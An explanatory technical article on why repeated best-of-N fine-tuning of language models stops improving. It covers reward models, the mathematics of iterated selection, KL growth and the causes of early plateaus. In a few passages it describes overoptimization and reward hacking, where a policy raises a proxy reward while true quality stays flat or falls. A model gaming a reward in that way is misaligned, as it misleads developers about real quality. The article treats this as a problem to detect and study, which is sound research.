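# Reward saturation in repeated best-of-N training

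## The training loop and the ways it can stop improving

Best-of-N training improves a language model using its own output. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, a second model scores them, and the developer trains the first model further on the highest-scoring answers. Developers often repeat this cycle. The early rounds tend to bring clear gains and the later ones little or nothing, at least while the scoring model stays the same. This levelling off is called reward saturation. A flat score can have several causes, some harmless and some not, and a developer cannot tell them apart from the score alone.

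### The policy and the reward model

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a given prompt x, the policy is a probability distribution over possible answers y, and training changes the probabilities. Because each answer is sampled from this distribution, the same prompt can produce different answers.

The scores come from a reward model. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, so developers collect comparisons: an annotator sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to predict the annotators' choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from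 1952:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximizing the average of log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all comparisons.

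The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions. A score of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and the formula sets no maximum that a developer could measure progress against. Scores for answers to different prompts are not strictly comparable either, since annotators never compared those answers.

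### The loop

Best-of-N sampling means sampling N answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this use, which leaves the policy unchanged, from fine-tuning on the winning answers. Without fine-tuning, the model has to generate N answers every time a user wants one. Fine-tuning moves that extra computation into training, in the hope that a single answer from the new policy will be about as good as the best of N from the old one.

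*RAFT* (Reward rAnked FineTuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) is a simple version of the repeated procedure. It starts with a fixed reward model and a policy that has already had ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Each round has three steps.

1. **Collect.** Draw a batch of prompts. For each prompt, sample N answers from the current policy.
2. **Rank.** Score all N answers with the reward model. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and discard the rest.
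3. **Fine-tune.** Train the current policy on the kept answers with the ordinary supervised loss, which raises the probability of each word in them. The result is the policy for the next round.

Dong and colleagues say to continue training "until the reward converges", a stopping rule based only on the reward model's score. In their experiments, they used batches of 2,048 prompts and an N of 8, 16 or 32, and treated a run as converged once the reward had stayed around the same level for three rounds in a row. This took between 10 and 18 rounds.

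The same procedure, or a close variant, has several other names. Lambert calls it rejection sampling, a term from computational statistics for drawing from an easy distribution and discarding samples that fail a test, and lists Meta's Llama 2 chat models among those trained with it. The term "rejection sampling fine-tuning" comes from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), where a sampled solution passes if it reaches the correct answer, and every distinct line of reasoning that passes can go into the training set.

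Repeated best-of-N training follows the same pattern as an older method called expert iteration. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play the board game Hex by having it imitate a slow tree search. They then used the improved network to guide a stronger search, and repeated the cycle. In best-of-N training, the expert is not a tree search but the policy itself, with N attempts and a judge to choose among them.

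In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) divide training into a Grow step, which samples answers, and an Improve step, which fine-tunes the model on them. ReST keeps every answer that scores above a threshold, not just the top one, and may run several Improve steps on the same samples, raising the threshold each time. They describe RAFT as the special case with one Improve step per Grow step. A later variant, from *Beyond Human Data* by Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), filters answers by correctness. It also fine-tunes the original base model in every round, whereas RAFT continues from the latest policy. This is meant to limit overfitting to the training task.

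The method is still used, often as one stage in a longer pipeline. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, describes a pass with N = 4 between two stages of reinforcement learning.

### One prompt through one round

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and N is 4. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Sampled answer | Reward model score | Human rating (0–10) |
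|---|---|---|
| A. Denies it: the cold keeps bread fresh | 0.2 | 1 |
| B. One correct sentence: starch recrystallizes faster in the cold, which firms the crumb | 0.9 | 7 |
| C. Long, well organized, with storage tips, but blames dry air in the fridge | 1.6 | 4 |
| D. Correct cause, storage tips, plainer style | 1.3 | 9 |

The four scores average 1.0. The ranking step keeps only C, which scored 1.6, for the training set, regardless of how far it leads the others. C leads D by only 0.3, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 57% chance that a person would prefer C to D. Fine-tuning then makes C more probable. Because the batch includes many other prompts, fine-tuning probably also reinforces features the winning answers share, such as length or a tidy layout.

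Suppose the same prompt comes up again in the next round. The new policy produces two close variants of C that score 1.6 each, a shorter variant that scores 1.5, and an answer like D that scores 1.3. The average score has risen from 1.0 to 1.5, but the best score is still 1.6, so selection now gains only 0.1 over the average, down from 0.6. If people rate each variant of C at 4 and the remaining answer at 9, the average human rating is 5.25, the same as before the training.

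### Three quantities to track

A developer running this loop would normally see the middle column of the table but not the right-hand one. The middle column shows the **proxy reward**, which is the score from the reward model that selects the training answers. It takes little compute and covers every answer in every round.

**True quality** is what the proxy reward stands in for, whether that is human judgment, correctness or usefulness. It is expensive to measure because people have to read the answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained other reward models, most of them far smaller, on those labels. They could then optimize against one of the trained models and check the result against the large one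 as often as they liked. The large model's score, called the gold reward, is also a stand-in for true quality, but the experiment treats it as the truth by definition.

The third quantity is the score on a **held-out benchmark**, a test set that is not used in training or in selecting answers. Outside such experiments, this score is often the closest thing to true quality that a developer can practically measure every round. It is useful because the loop optimizes the proxy reward directly but affects the benchmark score only through real changes in what the policy can do. A benchmark can still be the wrong test. For example, a score on school arithmetic problems is poor evidence about the quality of medical advice, and it may stay the same while the advice gets better or worse.

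### Saturation and overoptimization

The average proxy reward and a benchmark score usually both rise in the first rounds of training, but what happens in later rounds varies.

Sometimes both curves level off. This is called **saturation**, and it means that another round with the same reward model, the same N and similar prompts changes neither score by more than its noise. In the second round of the bread example, the proxy score was approaching saturation, with only 0.1 left to gain from selection.

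In other runs the proxy reward keeps rising while the benchmark score stays flat. The rise is expected. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimizing against a fixed learned reward almost always raises that reward but does not guarantee an improvement in the true reward. The flat benchmark score is harder to interpret. The policy may be getting better at something the benchmark does not test, such as tone, or the extra reward may come from features that the reward model scores too generously, as with the confident but wrong answer about dry air.

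The proxy reward can also rise while the benchmark score falls. When the fall reflects a real loss of quality, this is called **overoptimization**. Gao and colleagues tie the term to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their experiments, the gold reward first rose and then declined as optimization against the proxy continued. The related term "reward hacking" usually refers to the outputs rather than the trend. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses it for results that score highly but are of low quality.

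A falling benchmark score is evidence of overoptimization, not proof, because overoptimization is defined in terms of true quality. For example, fine-tuning on chat prompts might weaken a mathematical skill that the reward model never covered, yet people who use the model for chat could still find it improved. Human ratings measure true quality more directly. In the translation experiments of Gulcehre and colleagues, the proxy reward kept rising with further Grow steps, but human raters gave better scores to the model trained with only one.

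If a benchmark score stays flat while the proxy reward rises, this may also be an early stage of overoptimization. A curve that rises and then falls is nearly level around its peak, so a developer at that point can't yet see the decline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that as optimization gets stronger, the learned reward may keep increasing while true preference eventually levels off or decreases. The problem isn't limited to learned reward models. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training with programmed checks such as unit tests and exact-match answers, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

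### Why saturation is not proof of the best possible quality

Two flat curves do not show that the policy has found the best possible answers, although RAFT's stopping rule encourages that reading. Each round selects only the best of N answers sampled from the current policy. Dong and colleagues define the ideal policy as one that always gives the highest-scoring of all possible answers, and they concede that nobody can search that whole space. The loop can select an excellent answer only if the policy happens to produce it during sampling. If the policy produces that answer once in 10,000 attempts at a given prompt, a round with N = 16 has about a 0.16% chance of sampling it.

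Anthony and colleagues argue that progress per round of expert iteration depends on how far the expert outperforms the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice matches the expert it learned from. A best-of-N training run will therefore stall if the best of N samples is hardly better than a typical one, or if fine-tuning fails to transfer that advantage to the policy. Either can happen even when better answers are possible.

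The reward model may also stop distinguishing between answers while the policy can still improve. *GRRM* (2026) reports a case from machine translation that used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, instead of best-of-N fine-tuning. When the reward model graded each translation on its own, rewards rose almost to their ceiling early in training and gave little guidance afterwards. Rewards rose more gradually and stayed informative with a different reward model that compared the candidates with one another, so the early plateau was due in large part to the grading method.

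Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, use "reward saturation" more narrowly, to describe a prompt where every sampled answer earns the maximum reward. In best-of-N training, such a prompt produces a tie, so the choice of winner is arbitrary. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, only on mathematics problems it had already solved in eight out of eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised its average over eight benchmarks only slightly, from 28.15 to 28.93. When they had the model write deliberately wrong solutions and added these to the groups as negative examples, the average reached 31.53. The gain was modest, but it came from problems on which the original reward no longer distinguished between the model's answers.

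## How each round uses up the differences between answers

Best-of-N selection works only if the sampled answers get different scores, and each round of training makes the scores more alike. The rate is easiest to calculate under an idealization called exact distillation, which assumes that fine-tuning gives every answer exactly the probability it had under best-of-N sampling from the previous policy. Real fine-tuning only approximates this. The calculations below also keep the reward model fixed and use its scores without correcting for errors.

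### What one round does to the probabilities

Take a single prompt, and suppose that no two answers have exactly the same score. For an answer y, let p≤(y) be the probability that a random answer from the current policy π scores no higher than y, and let p<(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, prove that best-of-N sampling returns y with probability

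π_BoN(y) = π(y) × p≤(y)^(N−1) × Σ [p<(y) / p≤(y)]^(i−1), summing over i = 1, …, N

The first factor is the current probability of y. The second is a penalty for ranking low, which with N = 8 is about 0.93 for an answer at the 99th percentile of the policy's own output, but only 0.008 for an answer at the median. The third factor corrects for the chance of sampling the same answer more than once. It lies between 1 and N, and is close to N when each answer is rare. With N = 8, a rare answer at the median therefore becomes 16 times less likely in one round, while a rare answer at the very top becomes almost 8 times more likely.

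An answer's probability can grow at most N-fold in a round, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so changing their rewards has no effect unless it changes their order.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the same distribution more compactly:

π_BoN(y) = p≤(y)^N − p<(y)^N

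This is the probability that all N samples score no higher than y, minus the probability that they all score strictly lower.

### Many small selections equal one very large one

Let F₀(s) be the probability that an answer from the starting policy scores at most s. The best of N answers scores at most s only if all N of them do, so after one round the probability is F₀(s)^N. The second round raises this to the power N again, which gives F₀(s)^(N²). After t rounds,

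F_t(s) = F₀(s)^(N^t)

Running best-of-N training for t rounds therefore produces the same policy as picking the best of N^t answers from the starting policy. With N = 8, four rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 4,096 answers, although the developer samples only 32 per prompt.

Sessa and colleagues built a training method on this identity and tested it on a summarization model. When they distilled the best of 4, 8 or 16 samples from a fixed starting policy, the reward soon levelled off, earliest for the smallest N. When they periodically replaced the starting policy with the newly trained one, the reward kept rising throughout the run, even with N = 2. The plateau with a fixed starting policy is expected because, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out, a single round of distillation can only make the policy as good as best-of-N sampling from the policy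 it started with.

The identity also means that you can learn little from the number of rounds without knowing N. Three rounds with N = 2 have the same effect as one round with N = 8.

### How far the policy moves

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far training has moved a policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over answers from the new policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical policies are 0 nats apart.

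If rewards are continuous, so that ties never happen, the calculation is short. Label each answer by u, the fraction of the starting policy's answers that it beats. Under the starting policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n selection its density becomes n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u is −1/n. So

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n, with n = N^t

For N = 8, this gives the values below. The last column shows where the trained policy's median answer would rank among the starting policy's answers.

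| Rounds | Equivalent n | KL divergence (nats) | Rank of the median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.20 | top 8.3% |
| 2 | 64 | 3.17 | top 1.1% |
| 3 | 512 | 5.24 | top 0.14% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 7.32 | top 0.017% |

After the first round, each round adds about log 8, or 2.08 nats, to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, regardless of how the reward changes.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which earlier papers treated as exact for language models, is an upper bound. It is close when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. This guarantees an error below 0.1 nats at n = 8 only if no answer is more likely than about 1 in 1,100. At n = 4,096, the limit is about 1 in 335 million, which long free-form answers may well meet but one-word answers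 will not.

### Example: normally distributed rewards

Suppose the starting policy's rewards on a prompt follow a normal distribution. The expected maximum of n draws grows roughly like √(2 log n) standard deviations. After t rounds, n = N^t, so the average reward grows roughly with the square root of t. In the long run, doubling the total gain takes about four times as many rounds.

The exact values for N = 8 are below, in units of the starting policy's standard deviation.

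| Rounds | Average reward | Gain in this round | Reward spread afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 3.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The gain in each round equals the starting policy's headroom, which is the average score of its best-of-8 answers minus the average score of its single answers. The headroom shrinks as the spread of scores shrinks. Each round also produces a larger KL divergence than the one before. The first round raises reward by 1.42 standard deviations with a divergence of 1.20 nats, while the fourth raises it by 0.58 with a divergence of 2.08 nats.

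Measuring how often each policy beats the one before it would hide this slowdown. Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-n answer beats a single answer from the same policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and exactly that often when there are no ties. For n = 8, the rate is 89%. Every round is a best-of-8 selection from the previous policy, so the new policy beats its predecessor 89% of the time in both round one and round four, but by a smaller margin in round four.

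In this example the gains shrink but never reach zero, because a normal distribution has no maximum. A language model with a limited vocabulary and a length limit can give only finitely many answers, so its score has a maximum.

### Example: right-or-wrong rewards

Now suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the developer breaks ties at random. Best-of-N fails only if all N samples are wrong. A policy that starts with success rate p therefore reaches 1 − (1 − p)^(N^t) after t rounds. With N = 8:

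| Starting success rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 20% | 83.2% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% | 99.4% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 40.1% | 98.3% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A prompt that starts with a 20% success rate gets most of its possible improvement in the first round and has almost none left after the second. Once every sampled answer is correct, the policy stops changing and the KL divergence stops growing. For this prompt the divergence can never exceed log 5 (1.61 nats), whereas the formula for continuous rewards already gives 3.17 nats in the second round. Beirami and colleagues use a simpler case with two equally likely answers, only one of them correct. There, the true divergence stays below log 2 (0.69 nats) however large n becomes.

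A prompt with a 0% success rate also stays at 0%, because all its answers are equally wrong. As with a prompt whose answers are all correct, every answer gets the same reward, so selection can't favor any of them.

Average accuracy over many prompts can rise less smoothly than accuracy on any one prompt. If each row of the table covers a fifth of the prompts, average accuracy starts at 14.2%, rises to 38.3%, 50.7%, 67.9% and 79.7%, and then levels off at 80%. The third round gains more than the second because the 1% prompts start improving quickly just as the easier ones have little room left to improve. So even under exact distillation, gains don't have to shrink in every round, and one weak round doesn't prove that a run has finished.

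These figures also show how optimistic the idealization is. In practice, eight samples on a prompt the model answers correctly 0.1% of the time will rarely include a correct answer, so fine-tuning usually has none to copy.

### Each gain is made of differences

The two examples each assume a particular distribution of rewards. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their motivating case, an image generator shows a user several pictures, and the user's favorite goes into the next generator's training data. The same mathematics applies to text.

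Their selection rule is softer than best-of-N. From K samples, the curator picks sample k with probability

e^(r(x_k)) / [e^(r(x_1)) + … + e^(r(x_K))]

With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry formula. In the earlier bread example, the softer rule would pick the top-scoring answer only 40% of the time and the runner-up 30% of the time.

Let r* be the highest reward that the starting policy can reach, and assume as before that training reproduces the selected distribution exactly. Ferbach and colleagues prove that

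E_(t+1)[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) × Var_t[e^r] / e^(r*)

Here E_t and Var_t are the mean and variance over answers from the policy after t rounds. The exponentiated reward e^r appears because the selection rule weights each answer by it. In words, each round raises the mean of e^r by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r.

The proof shows where the gain comes from. When the curator picks from K samples, the expected improvement over a random pick is a sum over all pairs of samples, and each pair contributes

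(e^(r(x_i)) − e^(r(x_j)))² / [e^(r(x_1)) + … + e^(r(x_K))]

divided by K. Two answers with the same reward contribute nothing. The denominator can't exceed K·e^(r*), and the average squared difference between two independent samples is twice the variance. Adding up the K(K − 1)/2 pairs gives the bound.

If the four answers in the bread example make up the whole policy, each with probability 25%, the variance of e^r is 1.92, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.29 on an average of 3.08. The second round's scores are more similar, so the variance falls to 0.28 and the guaranteed gain falls to 0.04.

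The gains themselves must shrink toward zero because the average of e^r can never exceed e^(r*), which keeps their total over all rounds finite. The shrinking lower bound alone wouldn't prove this. Each gain is at least a fixed multiple of that round's variance, so the variances must also add up to a finite total and therefore fall to zero. Ferbach and colleagues also show that the average of e^r converges to e^(r*).

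### Where the loop can stop

Ferbach and colleagues also find that another round leaves a policy unchanged exactly when its answers to a prompt all have the same reward. The same is true of best-of-N selection. By the identity above, a further round changes nothing only if F(s)^N = F(s) for every score s. This means F(s) is always 0 or 1, so F must jump from 0 to 1 at a single score.

That score need not be a good one. A policy that gives only bad answers, all with the same score, is stuck just as firmly as one that gives only excellent answers. What rules this out in the theorem is its assumptions about the starting policy:

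- Its rewards have an upper limit, r*.
- It has a positive probability of producing answers with rewards as close to r* as one likes.

The second assumption is weaker than it looks, because r* is defined as the smallest number that no reward from the starting policy exceeds. This can be lower than the highest possible reward.

The differences between answers run out only if rewards have an upper limit. Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which has no maximum. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in the limit of very large K, each round of the softer rule multiplies the probability of every answer by e^r and rescales the total to 1. This raises the mean reward by exactly 1 and leaves the spread unchanged, so every later round does the same.

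Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, work out the end point for best-of-N selection itself. They assume finitely many possible answers, each with a positive starting probability. As the number of rounds grows, the policy approaches the starting policy restricted to the top-scoring answers:

π_∞(y) = π₀(y) / (total starting probability of all top-scoring answers), if y has the top score, and 0 otherwise

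If two correct answers start at 15% and 5% and every other answer is wrong, they end at 75% and 25%, because selection never changes the ratio between answers that tie. But if the reward model gives its top score to just one answer, the final policy produces that answer every time. Ferbach and colleagues reach the same limit for their softer rule if the starting policy has a positive probability of scoring exactly r*, not just close to it.

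Yang and colleagues also describe the limiting policy as an equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the reward model's scores determine whose answer is better. No other policy can beat the limiting policy more than half the time, counting a tie as half a win. This is a strong form of optimality, but it is measured by the same reward model that was used to select the training answers.

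Using up these differences can take many rounds. A top answer becomes common only once N^t is roughly 1 divided by its starting probability. With N = 16, the earlier 1-in-10,000 answer would reach 2.5% after two rounds, 34% after three and 99.9% after four. With N = 8, an answer that starts at one in a trillion needs about 14 rounds to become common. Exact distillation explains why gains eventually fade, but for many prompts they would continue well beyond the few rounds after which real runs often stall.

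Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the loss of variety with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, the generator was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. Although this reward didn't target any particular class, the class proportions still became more unequal, probably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

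### What changes when reference data stays in the mix

Developers can also add examples from a fixed source to every round, such as human-written answers or samples from the starting policy. This reference data keeps bringing back lower-scoring answers, so the variance no longer falls to zero. The average reward can still level off even though the answers differ, because the gain from selection can be offset by the drop from the reference data.

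Ferbach and colleagues prove two results for a loop that starts from the reference distribution. First, the average exponentiated reward in every later round exceeds its starting value by at least a fixed amount. Second, if selected answers make up less than 1/K of the training data, the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds a fixed limit. For K = 8 with one selected answer for every 14 reference answers, the limit is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The proof of this limit requires only that selection multiply no probability by more than K, so the limit also holds for best-of-8 training. Without reference data, four rounds of that training could raise the KL divergence to 7.32 nats.

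In one image experiment, mixing two parts real pictures with one part selected pictures kept the classes roughly balanced. The reward rose at first and then levelled off.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend this analysis to curators who disagree with one another. They prove that the policy converges to the same end point from any starting policy if reference data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of each round's training set. With K = 4 and 80% reference data, the distance to that end point shrinks by at least a fifth in every round. It is still an open question whether the loop always converges with a smaller share of reference data. The guarantee leaves little room for selected answers, which at K = 8 must make up less than an eighth of the training data.

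In return, the loop becomes much less sensitive to small changes in the reward. Without reference data, if the two best answers to a prompt score 1.60 and 1.59, the policy ends up giving only the first. If the first score drops by 0.01 and the second rises by 0.01, it ends up giving only the second. Zhao and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen whenever the starting policy has some chance of producing answers that score just below the top, so a tiny error in the reward model can decide the final answer. They also prove a bound for training with reference data. With K = 4 and 80% reference data, changing every score by up to 0.01 shifts the probability of any set of answers by at most one percentage point, no matter how many rounds the training runs.

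## Why real runs stop earlier than the mathematics predicts

Under exact distillation, one round makes a single answer from the new policy as good as the best of N from the old one. The published RAFT runs never got that far, even after ten or more rounds. Dong and colleagues list the average reward of the starting policy's best-of-N answers and that of the final policy, which answers each prompt once:

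| Training temperature | N | Starting policy, best of N | Final policy, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 3.41 | 2.198 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2.91 | 2.180 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.48 | 2.143 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 3.43 | 2.294 |

Every run improved greatly on the starting policy, whose single answers scored 0.772, but ended below the level that one perfect round would have reached.

A low sampling temperature favors the most likely words, and a high one gives more varied answers. Dong and colleagues tested every final policy at 0.7, regardless of its training temperature, so the first row is the fairest comparison. It also has the widest gap. There, the policy gained 1.43 points, or 54% of the initial 2.64-point difference between single answers and the best of eight.

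The policy in these runs was LLaMA-7B, and the prompts came from a public collection of conversations about being helpful and harmless. The reward model's preferences matched the human annotators' on about 75% of held-out comparisons. In each round, the policy trained for two passes over the 2,048 winning answers, without a KL penalty to keep it near its starting point.

At temperature 1.0, runs with N = 8 took 15 to 18 rounds to meet RAFT's stopping rule, and runs with N = 16 or 32 took 10 to 12. Fifteen perfect rounds with N = 8 would match picking the best of about 35 trillion answers.

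Larger N also led to a higher plateau. At temperature 0.85, the final reward was 2.180 for N = 8, 2.251 for N = 16 and 2.329 for N = 32. Under exact distillation, N would change how fast the policy reaches its end point but not the end point itself. The runs probably settled where the gain from selection equalled the loss from fine-tuning in each round. A larger N would increase the gain from selection, so the two would balance at a higher reward.

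Dong and colleagues did not test the possible causes separately, so much of the evidence comes from other experiments.

### Fine-tuning is an imperfect copy of best-of-N

With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, fine-tuning on the winners would in theory reproduce the best-of-N distribution exactly, because an exact match minimizes the loss. When the match is imperfect, the loss penalizes some errors less than others.

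KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure the mismatch:

- **Forward KL** averages log(π_BoN(y) / π(y)) over answers from best-of-N sampling. Minimizing it is the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the winners.
- **Backward KL** averages log(π(y) / π_BoN(y)) over the policy's own answers.

Suppose best-of-N sampling returns two good answers, A and B, 49.5% of the time each, and a bad answer, C, 1% of the time. Here are two policies that fail to match it:

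| Policy | A | B | C | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out policy, even though a third of its answers are bad, because the concentrated policy almost never produces B. Backward KL is lower for the concentrated policy. If real policies err by being too spread out, they will keep producing mediocre answers that selection should have removed.

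Sessa and colleagues compared forward KL, backward KL and an equal mixture of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence, as losses for news summarization. They measured reward by how each new summary ranked among the starting policy's summaries of the same article. Forward KL scored lowest on this measure with N = 4, 8 and 16. The mixture did about as well as backward KL, and it kept both KL divergences from the best-of-N distribution low.

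The comparison changes more than the direction of the divergence, though. Training with backward KL uses the current policy's own answers and makes the poor ones less likely, whereas training with forward KL only imitates the winning answers. Forward KL could therefore lag because it gets no information about bad answers.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) provides evidence that training only on the best sample leaves out useful information. Its experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarization, with eight samples per prompt. Fine-tuning on the best of the eight improved only marginally on the starting policy. Adding a second loss, which compares the best sample with the worst, brought the policy much closer to true best-of-8 sampling.

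A formula from the same work gives an idea of what the winners alone leave out. Exact best-of-n selection makes the best sample more likely relative to the worst, and the logarithm of that ratio rises on average by

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 this is 18.1 nats, a factor of about 76 million. Most of that change comes from making bad answers rarer, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train on the bad answers. The comparison loss, when used alone, can reach the target ratio by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Keeping some ordinary fine-tuning prevented this.

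Imperfect copying is the best-supported explanation for the gap in the RAFT table, because it appears after a single batch of best-of-N data, before repeated rounds can reduce the policy's diversity. The size of the effect is less certain, because the BoNBoN experiments used a learning rate one-fortieth of RAFT's, and plain fine-tuning might have achieved more with larger steps.

Changing the loss may also make later reinforcement learning less effective. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) studies a related setting, where a small model learns from a larger teacher instead of from its own best samples. Backward KL gave higher average accuracy than forward KL but less varied answers, and models trained with it were more likely to stall or get worse during later reinforcement learning. In one case, a backward-KL model fell from about 45% to about 36% on a mathematics benchmark during that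 stage, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from about 40% to about 45%.

Even the immediate advantage of backward KL depends on the setting. *OPD Before RL* (2026) also used a teacher, and on a science task forward KL gave higher scores than backward KL at most checkpoints, as well as more varied output.

### Gains on one prompt may not carry over to others

The calculations for exact distillation treat each prompt separately and assume that the policy improves on all of them in every round. RAFT trains on only 2,048 prompts per round, so eighteen rounds cover at most 36,864 of the 82,147 available. More than half never appear in training, and many of the others may appear only once. Most of the improvement on a given prompt therefore has to come from what the policy learns on other prompts.

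Some features of a good answer transfer more easily than others. For example, a policy trained on answers about bread might learn to name a cause and add a practical tip, which would help with many household questions. It might also learn that starch recrystallizes in the cold, but that fact would help with very few of them.

RAFT's results show incomplete transfer directly, since at a training temperature of 0.7 the reward was much lower on test prompts than on training prompts. Dong and colleagues suggest that higher temperatures generalize better, which may be why the final rewards at 0.7 and 1.0 were so close even though the best-of-8 targets were almost a point apart. But transfer can also work well. Training an image generator on only the ten CIFAR-10 class names also improved its pictures for CIFAR-100 class names.

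More samples may not help if they come from similar prompts. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes diminishing returns from adding self-generated training pairs and recommends stricter filtering and more varied prompts instead. It attributes the slowdown to redundant data and to errors by the model that checks the answers, so it does not show how much poor transfer alone contributes.

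### Capacity probably affects the level more than the timing

The derivation of RAFT assumes a model powerful enough to give the highest-scoring answer to every prompt. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so improving one answer can make another worse, and a small model has less capacity to avoid such conflicts.

An experiment by Dong and colleagues helps separate this limit from the others. They trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller and weaker model that started at a reward of −1.23. It stopped improving at 0.210 when trained on its own best samples, but reached 0.739 when trained on samples from a LLaMA-7B run instead. The small model therefore stopped at 0.210 because it had run out of good examples it could produce itself, not because it could learn no more.

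Capacity may explain part of the remaining gap between GPT-Neo and LLaMA-7B, which reached a reward of 2.329 with the same settings as the run that supplied the samples. But GPT-Neo skipped the initial fine-tuning on good answers, so capacity was not the only difference between the two models.

Model capacity is a weaker explanation for when runs stop. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that self-improvement without new information typically saturates after two or three rounds, regardless of the model's capacity. It suggests this happens because the policy settles on wrong answers to some questions and no longer produces useful alternatives.

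### Training on winners alone reduces variety

Researchers often track this loss of variety with entropy, which is high when the policy spreads probability over many possible next words and low when it almost always picks the same one. Training should reduce entropy somewhat, because a policy that stops giving wrong answers has fewer answers left. The decline is harmful when the policy also loses correct alternatives or settles on a wrong answer.

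When all correct answers get the same reward, selection leaves their relative proportions unchanged, so exact distillation would not cause the first kind of harm. But real training uses small samples. A method that makes up 5% of a policy's answers is missing from a set of four samples 81% of the time. Fine-tuning then makes other methods more likely, and if the rare one disappears from the samples altogether, later rounds cannot bring it back.

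*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect on mathematics problems with known answers. Each iteration sampled four solutions to each of 1,024 problems, and a program checked the final answers. These iterations make much smaller changes than RAFT's original rounds, so the number of iterations is not comparable to the number of rounds.

They compared plain RAFT with a variant called RAFT++, which still trains only on the highest-reward answers but corrects for the fact that the policy changes while it works through a batch. For each word, RAFT++ computes the ratio

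s = π_new(word) / π_old(word)

where π_old is the policy that produced the samples. It also limits how far s can usefully rise. Once a word from a correct solution passes the upper limit, making it still more likely brings no further reduction in the loss. Both parts mattered, since the correction without the limit did worse than plain RAFT.

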